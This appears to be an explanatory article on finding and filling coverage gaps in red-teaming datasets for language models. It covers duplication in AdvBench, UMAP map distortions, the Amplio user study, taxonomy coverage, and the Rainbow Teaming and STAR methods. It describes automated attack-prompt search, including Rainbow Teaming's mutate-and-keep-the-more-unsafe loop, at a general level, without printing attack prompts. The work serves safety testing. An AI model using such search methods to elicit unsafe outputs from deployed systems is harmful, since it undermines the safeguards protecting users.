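# Interactive data augmentation for finding and filling gaps in red-teaming datasets

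## What it means for a red-teaming dataset to have gaps

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI model behave unsafely so that its developers can find and fix the faults. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy. To test a language model, a red teamer usually sends a text prompt to the model under test (the target model), reads the answer and judges whether it was safe. Testers collect their prompts in a red-teaming dataset so that they can run them again on the next model, compare models, or retrain a model on the cases it got wrong.

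Widely used red-teaming datasets differ a good deal in size. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four: AdvBench has 500 entries, HarmBench about 2,400 test cases, BeaverTails 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF about 38,000 human-produced comparisons. Each has its own definition of harm. Ten of the 22 practitioners interviewed for the paper reused existing datasets, and people who reuse a dataset often adopt its definition of harm along with its prompts.

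A dataset can only reveal failures in the areas it covers, and adding prompts to a weak one helps less than one would expect because new prompts tend to resemble the existing ones. One interviewee said that most sentences in BeaverTails reword the same harmful actions. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measures this repetition by counting entries as duplicates once their similarity passes a threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench is near-identical. At 0.85, only about 11% of its entries are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where variety matters less. HarmBench does better, with 16% duplicates compared with 3.5% in its own GSM8K sample.

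One design principle in *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is that adding a paraphrase of an existing prompt must not raise a dataset's coverage score. Coverage here means the share of the categories or features in a reference set that the dataset contains. The reference set is the taxonomy or larger dataset chosen for comparison.

No red-teaming dataset can cover every possible prompt. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why with an analogy from software testing. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 independent branches give over a billion paths, and testers have to infer how the program behaves on nearly all of them from the few they ran. That inference requires an assumption about where the errors lie, which the testers don't know. The problem is harder for prompts, which vary less predictably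 than program branches. Red-teamers therefore have to choose which gaps to fill in the time available, and they need to see the gaps to make that choice.

### Why free text hides its gaps

*Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, defines an empty space as a part of a dataset's desired range with few or no examples. Someone therefore has to decide what the dataset is for before any absence counts as a gap. The paper's running example is a list of paper titles from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The list presumably has nothing on crop rotation, and nobody would call that a gap.

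Gaps are easy to find in a table. Suppose a table of conference papers has one column for the research method and one for the country where the study took place. If you count the rows for each combination of method and country, a zero for "field experiment, Kenya" is a gap, and those two labels describe what to collect.

Free text, unlike a table, isn't already divided into attributes. The CHI title "Card-Based Approach to Engage Exploring Ethics in AI for Data Visualization" could go under ethics, card games, artificial intelligence or charts, and each way of categorizing the collection gives different counts and different gaps. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) also identifies the main difficulty as measuring attributes accurately in unstructured text, which has to happen before anyone can count them. Gaps in text are also harder to fill.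 Yeh and colleagues point out that one can rotate or crop a photograph and keep its subject, whereas most ways of distorting a sentence change its meaning.

Many practitioners sort prompts into a taxonomy of harms, which gives them categories to check for gaps. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one who considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. The researchers object that this assumes the taxonomy is complete and balanced, which their interviewees rarely questioned. If the taxonomy omits a harm, there is no empty category to reveal the gap. A category with many prompts may also contain only one idea worded in different ways, as the BeaverTails complaint suggests.

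Another way to look for gaps is to group prompts by meaning, without fixing the categories in advance. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) pooled prompts from five public safety datasets and found six clusters, which the datasets cover very unevenly. GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A team that relied on either alone would test one area heavily and others lightly, however many prompts it ran. But Bennion and colleagues warn that the software that turned the prompts into numbers and the Western views of harm in the datasets may both have shaped the clusters.

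### Measuring closeness and variety

That software is an embedding model. It turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The Apple researchers use lists of 768 numbers. A single number in the list means nothing that a person could read off, and only the position of the whole is useful. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ and ignores their lengths:

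$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is a fraction whose top is the sum of the products of matching numbers and whose bottom is the product of the two lengths. With only two numbers per text, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, so the texts are very close. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, meaning that they have no direction in common. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the cosine distance.

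The average distance of prompts from the centre of their dataset separates narrow collections from broad ones. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) measured this distance for harmless prompts, each embedded as a list of 384 numbers. The average was 0.50 for a set of business prompts and 0.55 for a medical set, compared with 0.79 for each of two general collections of chatbot conversations.

Variety comes in several kinds, and a dataset can have one without the others. Topical diversity is variety of subject, lexical diversity variety of words, and syntactic diversity variety of sentence structure. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), a study of machine-written stories, measures all of them with one recipe, which is to take every pair of texts, compute a distance and average the results:

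$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, and the measures differ only in the distance $d$. For meaning, which stands in for topic, $d$ is the cosine distance between embeddings. For words, it is 1 minus the fraction of all words in either text that appear in both. For structure, it is the same calculation on pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as "verb, noun".

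The invented titles "Exploring Ethics in Data Visualization" and "Exploring Ethics in Game Design" share three of their seven distinct words, so their lexical distance is 4/7, or about 0.57. Both follow the pattern verb, noun, preposition, noun, noun, so their syntactic distance is 0. A thousand more titles on this pattern could cover every subject at the conference without adding any structural variety. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) lists two cruder measures, the ratio of distinct words to all words and how much a collection compresses, since repetitive text takes less space.

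None of these averages can show where a gap is. If half of a dataset is about tax and half about cooking, the average distance between prompts is large, but the dataset still has no prompts on anything between or around those two subjects. High diversity is also easy to get. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score higher on lexical diversity than any serious dataset, but they would test nothing. Generated prompts therefore also need to be relevant, meaning that they still serve the purpose of the test. Wei and colleagues also build a version of relevance into their coverage scores, by requiring that harmless prompts add nothing to them.

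A distance gives the amount by which two texts differ and no description of the difference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply one. It is a neural network that rewrites a vector, here an embedding $x$, as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. An encoder computes a strength for every feature, $h=\sigma(W_{enc}x+b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is typically a function that sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from those strengths, $\hat{x}=W_{dec}h+b_{dec}$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make the following loss small, in the form that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives:

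$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared error between the original and the rebuilt embedding. The sparsity term adds up the strengths of all active features, so a feature stays active only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the sparsity term. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to the internal activations of language models, but Yeh and colleagues trained theirs on sentence embeddings, with 10,000 features, and had a language model label each one. For the title about cards, the strongest features include "Playing Cards, Game Cards" and "Ethics, Values, Morality". Each feature has its own direction in embedding space, called its concept vector. Before SAEs became popular, *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable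 Sentence Embeddings* (2018) had already used sparse features to make sentence embeddings much easier to interpret, with a moderate loss in quality.

### People who hunt for unknown unknowns

All of this helps someone who knows roughly what to look for. The harder cases are those nobody has thought of, which machine learning researchers call unknown unknowns. In Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, a known unknown is an example on which the model is unsure, such as a photograph that may or may not show a cat. An unknown unknown is an example on which the model is confident but wrong, so checking the examples it is unsure about will never find one.

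In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find gaps in a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Checking pages at random is an inefficient way to find the hateful pages such a classifier misses. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier is right 95% of the time, inspectors must read about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. So the researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. They paid a bonus of up to 50 cents, which was larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

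The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, so the researchers split the task in two to get harmful pages that it had missed. In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, against 9% in a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the rates were over 25% and 16%. Sampling only pages the classifier was unsure about could also raise the error rate, so it is more telling that in a quarter of the errors players found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence.

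Later work tried to automate part of the search. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides the data into regions and uses an algorithm to learn which regions contain the most high-confidence mistakes, so that the search can focus on them.

Yeh and colleagues use the phrase slightly differently, to mean the edge cases and potential harms that a dataset leaves out because its makers never thought of them. Players of *Beat the Machine* soon saw how the classifier had labeled each page, but someone who finds a sparse area in a dataset doesn't yet know whether the target model fails there.

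### What practitioners say they lack

Before building anything, the Apple researchers interviewed 12 colleagues who work on data augmentation, which means making new examples, usually from existing ones, to add to a dataset. Each interview lasted about half an hour. Five of the 12 were machine-learning researchers or engineers, four were managers and three were software engineers. Half worked with text and the others with images, video or code. Six augmented data for fine-tuning models, four for evaluating them, which includes red teaming, and two for training.

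Nine of them worked with hundreds to a few thousand examples, and only three with millions or billions. One explained that their team often collects data about a specific issue and needs very specific examples. With a few thousand examples or fewer, a person can realistically look at individual sentences and choose among them.

Seven of the 12 people had trouble seeing how varied their data was, above all by topic. One said that existing metrics could not assess topics in the detail the team needed. Five struggled to work out where to augment, and one asked, "How do you know what's missing?" Six raised concerns about control and interpretability. Product designers and engineers distrust a method they can't follow, and several people found language models hard to direct. Six also worried about quality. The new examples have to be both diverse and relevant, and checking them usually means reading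 them, which is nearly impossible for a large dataset.

These dozen people all work at Apple and were talking to colleagues, and only half of them handle text, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is elsewhere. People outside Apple probably have the same complaints. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied practitioners in eight countries, most of them doctoral students, who describe the same trouble with repetitive prompts.

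Practitioners' existing methods range from structured to free-form. At the structured end, people write examples by hand, which is slow, or fill in templates. A template such as "A [method] for [users] in [place]", with a list of words for each slot, gives complete control and lets people count which combinations are still missing, but it can only produce titles of that shape. At the free-form end, a language model can write fifty new titles in seconds, but the output is hard to steer, and finding a prompt that steers it is laborious. One interviewee at Apple called the resulting sentences "repetitive and very cookie cutter". Some people use both methods. A practitioner in the other study had a language model write prompts for listed risk categories, for breadth, and added human-written ones because they were more nuanced.

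In Yeh and colleagues' approach, the software suggests directions and a person decides which to follow and what to keep. Their tool, Amplio, shows a dataset as a map of points and generates new sentences from one the user picks, by interpolating towards another sentence, adding or removing concepts, or prompting a language model. Eighteen professional red teamers at Apple tried all three methods in sessions of about an hour, using a sample of 1,000 prompts from an Anthropic dataset.

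## Looking for sparse regions on a map of the prompts

Each dot on Amplio's map is one prompt, and the software has to work out where on the screen to put it. The procedure runs in this order:

1. An embedding model called gtr-t5-base turns each prompt into 768 numbers.
2. UMAP, a widely used projection method, reduces the 768 numbers to two, which give the dot's horizontal and vertical position.
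3. If the dataset comes with category labels, Amplio uses them. If not, it sorts the prompts into clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each prompt to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.
4. GPT-4 writes a name for each cluster.
5. The user colours the dots and filters them by category, length or origin (whether a prompt came with the dataset or is new).

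Hovering over a dot shows its sentence, length and category. A sidebar has a bar chart of the categories and a histogram of sentence lengths, and a searchable table lists every prompt. When the user clicks a dot, Amplio can fade all the others except the ten nearest by cosine similarity, or all those outside the dot's cluster. Yeh and colleagues chose UMAP partly because it can place new sentences on an existing map, so users immediately see where the prompts they generate appear relative to the existing ones.

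Someone has to choose the number of clusters, and k-means then puts every prompt into one of them. With 20 clusters, three CHI titles on sign-language keyboards would probably end up in a bigger cluster on text entry, which GPT-4 would name after the majority. With 200, they might get their own cluster. One red teamer in the study wanted Amplio to load the team's own safety taxonomy instead of using labels from a language model.

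### Where the red teamers started

The 18 red teamers had about five minutes to explore the map of 1,000 prompts before they began generating new ones. Seven started from clusters with few points. Four chose the categories they found most controversial or interesting, and three chose very short or very long sentences. Another four looked for visual outliers. One of these wanted to know why there was less density around dots "that seem far away from the other points."

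Only the search for visual outliers needs a map. A bar chart is enough to find small categories, and a histogram is enough to find prompts of unusual length. Looking for controversial categories isn't a search for gaps, but it may be a sensible use of a short session, since a red teamer's sense of where a model is likely to fail has some value.

### How UMAP places the dots

An isolated dot may or may not be meaningful, depending on how UMAP placed it. The method, introduced in *UMAP* (2018), first links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the dots so that linked ones lie close together.

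The first phase works on the original embeddings. For each prompt, UMAP finds the $k$ closest others and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d-\rho)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the neighbour and $\rho$ is the distance to the closest neighbour, so the closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets $\sigma$ separately for each prompt so that the prompt's $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$.

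Suppose that $k$ is 3 and that a title about chatbots has its three closest neighbours at distances of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Its weights have to add up to about 1.58, so they are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. A title about sign-language keyboards has its three closest neighbours at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. These distances are five times as large, but UMAP also picks a $\sigma$ five times as large for this title, so the weights are again 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The weights no longer show that the second title is much farther from its neighbours than the first.

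A link can have two different weights, $a$ and $b$, one computed from each of the prompts it connects. UMAP combines them as $a+b-ab$, which equals 1 if either weight is 1. So even a very isolated prompt keeps a full-strength link to its closest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

In the second phase, UMAP starts from a rough layout and adjusts it many times, pulling linked dots together and pushing each dot away from a random sample of the others. The moves get smaller until the layout settles. The push between two unlinked prompts depends only on where their dots are on the map, so it is the same whether the prompts just missed being neighbours or are on unrelated subjects.

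### What the map keeps and what it loses

This process preserves closeness best. *Ptolemy* (2026), which presents a UMAP map of data analyses, ranks the inferences a reader might draw from such a map by how reliable they are. The most reliable is that close neighbours are similar, and cluster membership follows from that. Dots far apart are unrelated, but doubling the distance between them doesn't make them twice as unrelated. Position on the page means nothing, so prompts in the top left corner needn't have anything in common beyond their closeness.

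Even groups that are far apart on the map can be similar. *EmbedOR* (2025) compared projections of handwritten digits, and UMAP drew the 4s and 7s well away from the 1s, although these digits are quite similar and easy to confuse in the original data. The pushing in the second phase created the white space between those groups.

UMAP preserves density poorly. *MAPLE* (2026) traces this to UMAP's first phase, which assumes that the data are evenly spread. Real data rarely are, and any error in the links carries through to the layout. The assumption is a problem for anyone looking for sparse regions, because they want to see uneven density. The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* also acknowledges false tears, where the method splits one cluster into pieces. On a map of prompts, a false tear would look like a gap in the middle of a subject.

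The user's settings also change the amount of white space. A small $k$ tends to break the map into many separate pieces, while a large one averages out the fine detail. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly dots can pack together. The *UMAP* paper treats it as essentially a matter of appearance, so a user could shrink or enlarge the blank areas without changing any prompts.

UMAP can also show structure in data that is pure noise, though this risk falls as the dataset grows. The *UMAP* paper separately advises care with fewer than 500 samples, because UMAP's computational shortcuts can give poor layouts at that size. Some of the datasets Amplio is meant for have fewer than 500 samples.

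UMAP uses random sampling, so two runs on the same data also give different maps. The *UMAP* paper reports that UMAP's maps are much more stable than those of t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. In a test on a million blood-cell measurements, a map of 5% of the data agreed well with the map of all of it. But that sample still had 50,000 points, so the test is weak evidence about a dataset of 1,000 prompts.

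Redrawing the map a few times is still worthwhile. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers in some datasets change from run to run, so a blank area that disappears on the second run was not a real gap. But the paper also found datasets on which the projection is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise, so a blank area that comes back every time may still be meaningless.

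No method removes the problem completely. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all inputs. This includes the local closeness that *Ptolemy* calls reliable, so "reliable" can only mean good enough to act on after reading the sentences.

### How analysts misread these maps

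Researchers have known most of this for years, but people still misread the maps. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers that use projections for visual data analysis and sorts the analysts' work into seven tasks. UMAP suits three of them, which are finding a point's neighbours, outliers and clusters. It doesn't suit the other four, which are judging the distance between points, the distance between clusters, the separation of labelled classes and the density of a cluster.

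UMAP appeared in 31 of the papers and had the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four most common methods. About 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The researchers interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work, and three said they picked UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to a less familiar method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly read distances between clusters from projections that don't preserve them.

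The ratio of misuse is rough because Jeon and colleagues judged each paper by its method and ignored the settings, which almost none of the papers reported. They also sometimes had to infer the task from a case study. The list of tasks is better supported, since it draws on earlier benchmarks and on user studies in which people tried the tasks with different projections.

By that list, the map was fairly well suited to the red teamers who looked for clusters or outliers. Another red teamer wondered why there was less density around some dots, which can't be determined from a UMAP map. It is reasonable to look more closely at a prompt that stands apart on the map, but UMAP links each prompt at full strength to its closest neighbour, so a prompt that is just as isolated in the original space may sit at the edge of a cluster and go unnoticed.

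Jeon and colleagues recommend older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) for comparing distances and densities. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots the points along the first two, but it shows clusters less well. Amplio would work with any projection that can place new points on an existing map, so a team could look at both kinds of map.

### Blank areas, small clusters and missing subjects

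Yeh and colleagues use "empty space" to mean the thinly covered parts of a dataset's desired range. When they turned their interviews into a design, they also used it to mean clusters with only a few sentences. The blank areas of the map are a metaphor for both. The metaphor helps explain the tool, but relying on it while using the tool is risky.

A blank area on the map is a place where UMAP put no dots. It may reflect a real gap between two subjects in the embeddings, or UMAP may have created it by separating similar prompts or pushing dots apart. Yeh and colleagues note that the empty spaces in the plot may not match the original embeddings.

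A small cluster means the dataset has some prompts on a subject, but perhaps not enough. Three titles on sign-language keyboards may be plenty for a general collection of conference papers but far too few for a test of accessibility tools. The size of a cluster also depends on the number of clusters chosen for k-means.

A subject with no prompts has no dot or cluster on the map and no bar in the chart. It may not leave a blank area either, because UMAP arranges only the prompts it receives. If someone deleted every title about robots from the CHI list and drew the map again, the remaining dots would spread over the page and leave no gap where the robot titles had been. To notice that a subject is missing, users need knowledge from outside the dataset, either their own or from a taxonomy or larger collection they can compare it against.

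The map is least helpful for finding missing subjects, which matter most to red teamers looking for unknown unknowns. It may still help indirectly. One participant said that seeing the categories and the scatterplot can help red teamers "think in different directions", which is plausible because reading the existing prompts is a good way to notice missing subjects.

### When the new points missed the line

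Some participants saw the distortion when they tried interpolation, in which the user draws an arrow on the map from one sentence to another and Amplio generates sentences in between. The dots for the new sentences often landed away from the arrow. "I don't have a good idea of what the line is supposed to represent," one participant said.

The arrow on the screen is straight, but Amplio computes the in-between embeddings along a straight line through 768 dimensions, which UMAP doesn't keep straight on the map. For example, a title about card games might be on the left edge of the map and one about tourism on the right, while the embedding halfway between them is closest to a group of titles about museum exhibits. If UMAP placed the museum titles at the top of the map, the new title also appears there, far from the arrow but in the right place for its meaning.

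Yeh and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the projection, but some of it may arise earlier. Amplio turns the in-between embedding into words, has a language model correct the grammar, and then embeds the finished sentence. Any change of meaning during these steps shifts the embedding before UMAP projects it onto the map.

A similar effect makes it hard to judge from the map whether a new prompt has filled a gap. UMAP places a new prompt near its closest neighbours in the dataset, even if it is unlike any of them. Its dot can therefore land beside existing prompts and make it look similar to them.

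### How systematic the search is

Yeh and colleagues write in their abstract that Amplio improves diversity by "systematically identifying empty data spaces". The software does part of this by counting the prompts in every category, drawing the counts as bars and letting the user filter by them. A user who worked through the bars from shortest to longest would be searching systematically.

But users have to find sparse regions by eye, because Amplio doesn't calculate how sparse each region is or list the sparsest ones. The 18 red teamers did this in at least four different ways. Users also can't select a blank area and ask for prompts that belong there. If they click on white space while drawing an interpolation arrow, the arrowhead jumps to the nearest existing sentence.

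One participant said that the display let the team see gaps "in a more systematic way" than their usual practice, which another red teamer described as opening data files and hacking together whatever they could. A map with category counts is very likely an improvement on that. Yeh and colleagues also report that the participants generally filled different empty spaces, which they count in favour of having several people red-team together. It also suggests that the choice of gap depended a good deal on who was looking, since one would expect more agreement if the tool had identified the gaps. The researchers used the same two-dimensional map to judge whether the spaces had been filled, so some may not have been empty to begin with.

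A direct test would be to remove a known subject from a dataset and compare how many people notice the gap with and without the tool. The user study did not make this comparison, so it is fairer to say that Amplio displays sparse areas than that it "systematically identifies" them.

### Checking distances in the original space

A simple calculation on the embeddings supplies the density that UMAP loses. For each prompt $x$, compute the cosine distance to every other prompt $y$, sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the $k$-th:

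$$r_k(x)=\text{the } k\text{-th smallest value of } 1-\cos(x,y)$$

A prompt with a small $r_k$ has at least $k$ close neighbours, while one with a large $r_k$ is in a sparse region. The two titles from the UMAP example make a good test, along with an invented third title about devices that emit smells. The invented title has a near-copy in the dataset and nothing else nearby.

| Title about | Closest neighbour | 2nd closest | 3rd closest ($r_3$) |
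|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sign-language keyboards | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Devices that emit smells | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

UMAP gave the first two titles identical weights, but the keyboard title's $r_3$ is five times that of the chatbot title, as it should be. The smell title shows why $k$ should be larger than 1. Because of its near-copy, it looks like the most crowded of the three when measured by its closest neighbour, but it is the most isolated when measured by its third closest. In general, $k$ has to be larger than the number of near-copies a prompt is likely to have, so a dataset as repetitive as AdvBench needs either a large $k$ or deduplication first.

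For 1,000 prompts, there are 499,500 pairs to compare, which a laptop can do easily. The user can sort the prompts by $r_k$ and read the top twenty or thirty. Some will be junk, such as garbled text or a sentence in the wrong language, because those have no close neighbours either. The others cover subjects that appear only once or twice in the dataset, and they are good candidates for parent sentences, the existing sentences from which a tool generates new ones. The values of $r_k$ also depend on the embedding model, so it makes sense to compare them within one dataset and one model rather than look for a universal threshold.

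A blank area has no prompt to measure, but the user can write one. For example, if there is white space between the titles on games and those on education, the user can write a title on classroom board games and embed it. If its third-closest neighbour is at a distance of 0.09, the dataset already has similar titles and the blank area is probably an artefact. If the distance is 0.50, the title is new to the dataset. A title on crop rotation would also be new, so a person still has to decide whether a new title belongs in the dataset. This check only works for subjects the user can think of.

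Amplio already uses the same cosine similarity to find the ten nearest neighbours of any prompt the user clicks. It could also calculate $r_{10}$ for every prompt and offer it as another way to colour the dots. This small addition would make the claim of systematic identification much easier to defend.

### Embedding Atlas and other map tools

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a general tool for maps of this kind, which Apple has released as open source. Three of the people who made Amplio also worked on it. The program embeds a dataset, projects it with UMAP, finds and names clusters, and shows the map beside a table and charts of the data's other columns. A selection in one chart filters the map and all the other charts. The user can also search for the nearest neighbours of any point, but the program doesn't generate new text. It draws up to 4 million points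 smoothly on a laptop, far more than most red-teaming datasets contain.

Embedding Atlas can run entirely in a web browser. According to InfoQ's *Embedding Atlas* (2025), it then computes the embedding and projection on the user's machine and sends no data elsewhere. This is useful for a team whose prompts are too sensitive to upload to someone else's server.

The program can draw contour lines around areas where dots are dense. As Ren and colleagues say, these help users quickly identify dense and sparse regions, but only of the UMAP map. Density is the projection's least trustworthy property, and the contours make it look convincing. The automatic clusters also come from density on the map, so if the projection wrongly separates prompts on one subject, they can end up in two clusters. Running k-means on the map positions would be no better because, according to the UMAP documentation's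 *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is a poor choice for UMAP's irregular shapes. Clustering the original embeddings avoids both problems.

The program does make the distance check easy to use. A user can calculate $r_k$ beforehand and load it along with the prompts. The program draws a histogram of any numerical column, so the user can select the highest values of $r_k$ and see where those isolated prompts are on the map. The program also accepts map positions from another method, such as PCA.

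Other tools do parts of the same job. TensorBoard's Embedding Projector, from 2016, popularised the format and can switch between UMAP, t-SNE and PCA. WizMap summarises millions of points at several levels of zoom. Nomic Atlas is a commercial cloud service, and DataMapPlot makes mostly static pictures for papers and talks. Latent Scope searches and clusters the data using sparse autoencoder features, which are the closest match among these tools to Amplio's concepts. In a comparison by two of its developers, who also chose the eight features to compare, Embedding Atlas had the most complete set.

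Ren and colleagues didn't run a user study. Their program has no side-by-side view for comparing two versions of a dataset, so a team that wants to see what a round of augmentation added has to put the old and new prompts in one file, with a column that labels each prompt as old or new, and colour the map by that column. In the paper's example of finding a skewed dataset, an imaginary analyst loads about 200,000 wine reviews and sees from the bar chart of countries, not the map, that most of the wines are from the United States.

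## Measuring what is missing against a reference

The analyst in the wine example could call the reviews skewed only because they knew that other countries also make plenty of wine. A bar chart shows how many reviews come from each country, but you can't tell whether Portugal has too few without knowing what the dataset should contain. To find what a dataset lacks, a team therefore has to compare it with a reference set.

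Coverage is then a simple fraction. Let $R$ be the categories or features in the reference set and $D$ the ones in the dataset:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|D\cap R|}{|R|}$$

The numerator is the number of items in both $D$ and $R$, and the denominator is the number of items in $R$. The gaps are the items in $R$ that aren't in $D$. Suppose a list of CHI titles has papers from 12 countries. If the reference set is the 15 countries that publish most in the field, and all 12 are among them, coverage is 0.80. If it is the 193 members of the United Nations, coverage is 0.06. The titles are the same in both cases, so a coverage figure means little without the name of its reference set.

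For a red-teaming dataset, the reference set can be a taxonomy of harms, another dataset, or the features an SAE has learned.

### Counting prompts per category

A taxonomy is the easiest option, because someone has usually written one already. The team labels each prompt, by hand or with a language model, and counts the prompts under each label.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to sort the prompts of a safety training set and three evaluation sets into eleven harm categories. The categories that each had under 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set but 38.6% of the evaluation prompts. After a standard form of safety training, three models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the evaluation prompts in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the others. Thin coverage is probably only part of the reason. Illegal activity had 26.1%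 of the training prompts, yet the models gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the evaluation prompts on it, close to the 24.2% for malware, which had only 2.1% of the training prompts.

The same kind of count works for whole benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts how many of 40 benchmarks mainly test each category of risk. Nine mainly test the safety of several agents working together, and seven test memory. None mainly tests robustness, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, though seven cover it secondarily. Whether robustness is a gap therefore depends on whether secondary coverage counts. The paper also warns that the benchmarks in a well-covered category can still use a narrow range of methods.

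Categories also differ in how much variety they contain, so the same number of prompts may be enough for one and too few for another. *HarmProfile* (2026) maps harmful texts that language models produced and finds that the privacy texts form a tight group, while the fraud texts are more spread out. The map uses t-SNE, which, like UMAP, preserves density poorly, so the difference in spread only suggests that the fraud texts are more varied.

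### Rainbow Teaming's grid

A single list of categories can't show that a dataset has plenty of prompts on fraud but only in the form of direct questions. For that, a team needs a grid with a second attribute. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, cross ten risk categories with ten attack styles, meaning general strategies such as role play. The result is an archive of 100 cells with room for one prompt in each. A program first fills the archive with prompts from a language model and then improves it in rounds:

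1. It picks a prompt at random from the archive, and a different cell to write for. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then again to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge, which is another language model, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

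After 2,000 rounds against two small Llama models, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4. The share of prompts judged to draw unsafe answers is called the attack success rate.

Samvelyan and colleagues report coverage for a harmless version of the search, which looks for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. Its grid has three attributes: topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch and left gaps mainly among the short questions. Rewriting existing questions evidently helps to fill cells that a language model leaves empty when it writes from scratch, which is encouraging for any tool that generates child sentences from parents.

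A full grid can still be repetitive, because categories overlap and one prompt with small changes may fit many cells. When the researchers turned off the similarity check in step 3, the grid was just as full and the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became about twice as compressible, a sign that its prompts had become much more alike.

The program also never checks that a new prompt belongs in its cell. It asks a language model for a prompt of a certain category and style, and files the result under those labels. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly because classifiers make mistakes, but language models don't always follow instructions. Reading a sample of the cells would help check whether the grid is a reliable record of coverage.

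One prompt per cell is very little for a test set. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes its quality threshold, so a cell can hold many. A team can then see which cells have few prompts as well as which have none.

### Giving each red teamer a cell to fill

People can fill a grid too. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, a paper from Google, gave human red teamers instructions that a program assembled from a template. For each conversation, the program picked random values for up to five parameters:

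- the rule of a safety policy that the red teamer should try to make the model break
- how hard to push, from low to high
- the everyday use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to ask about

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations this way with one of Google's models, with about 16 turns in each. They used the template because people left to themselves tend to return to familiar subjects and easily exploited weaknesses. Paying for more conversations doesn't solve this, since many people may find the same weakness.

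The conversations covered the combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, except for three groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants. The researchers could therefore test combinations as well as single attributes. A statistical model with terms for the combinations fitted the results significantly better than one that treated race and gender separately. In particular, the target model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A dataset with enough prompts on each race and each gender, but few on the combinations, could easily have failed to show this.

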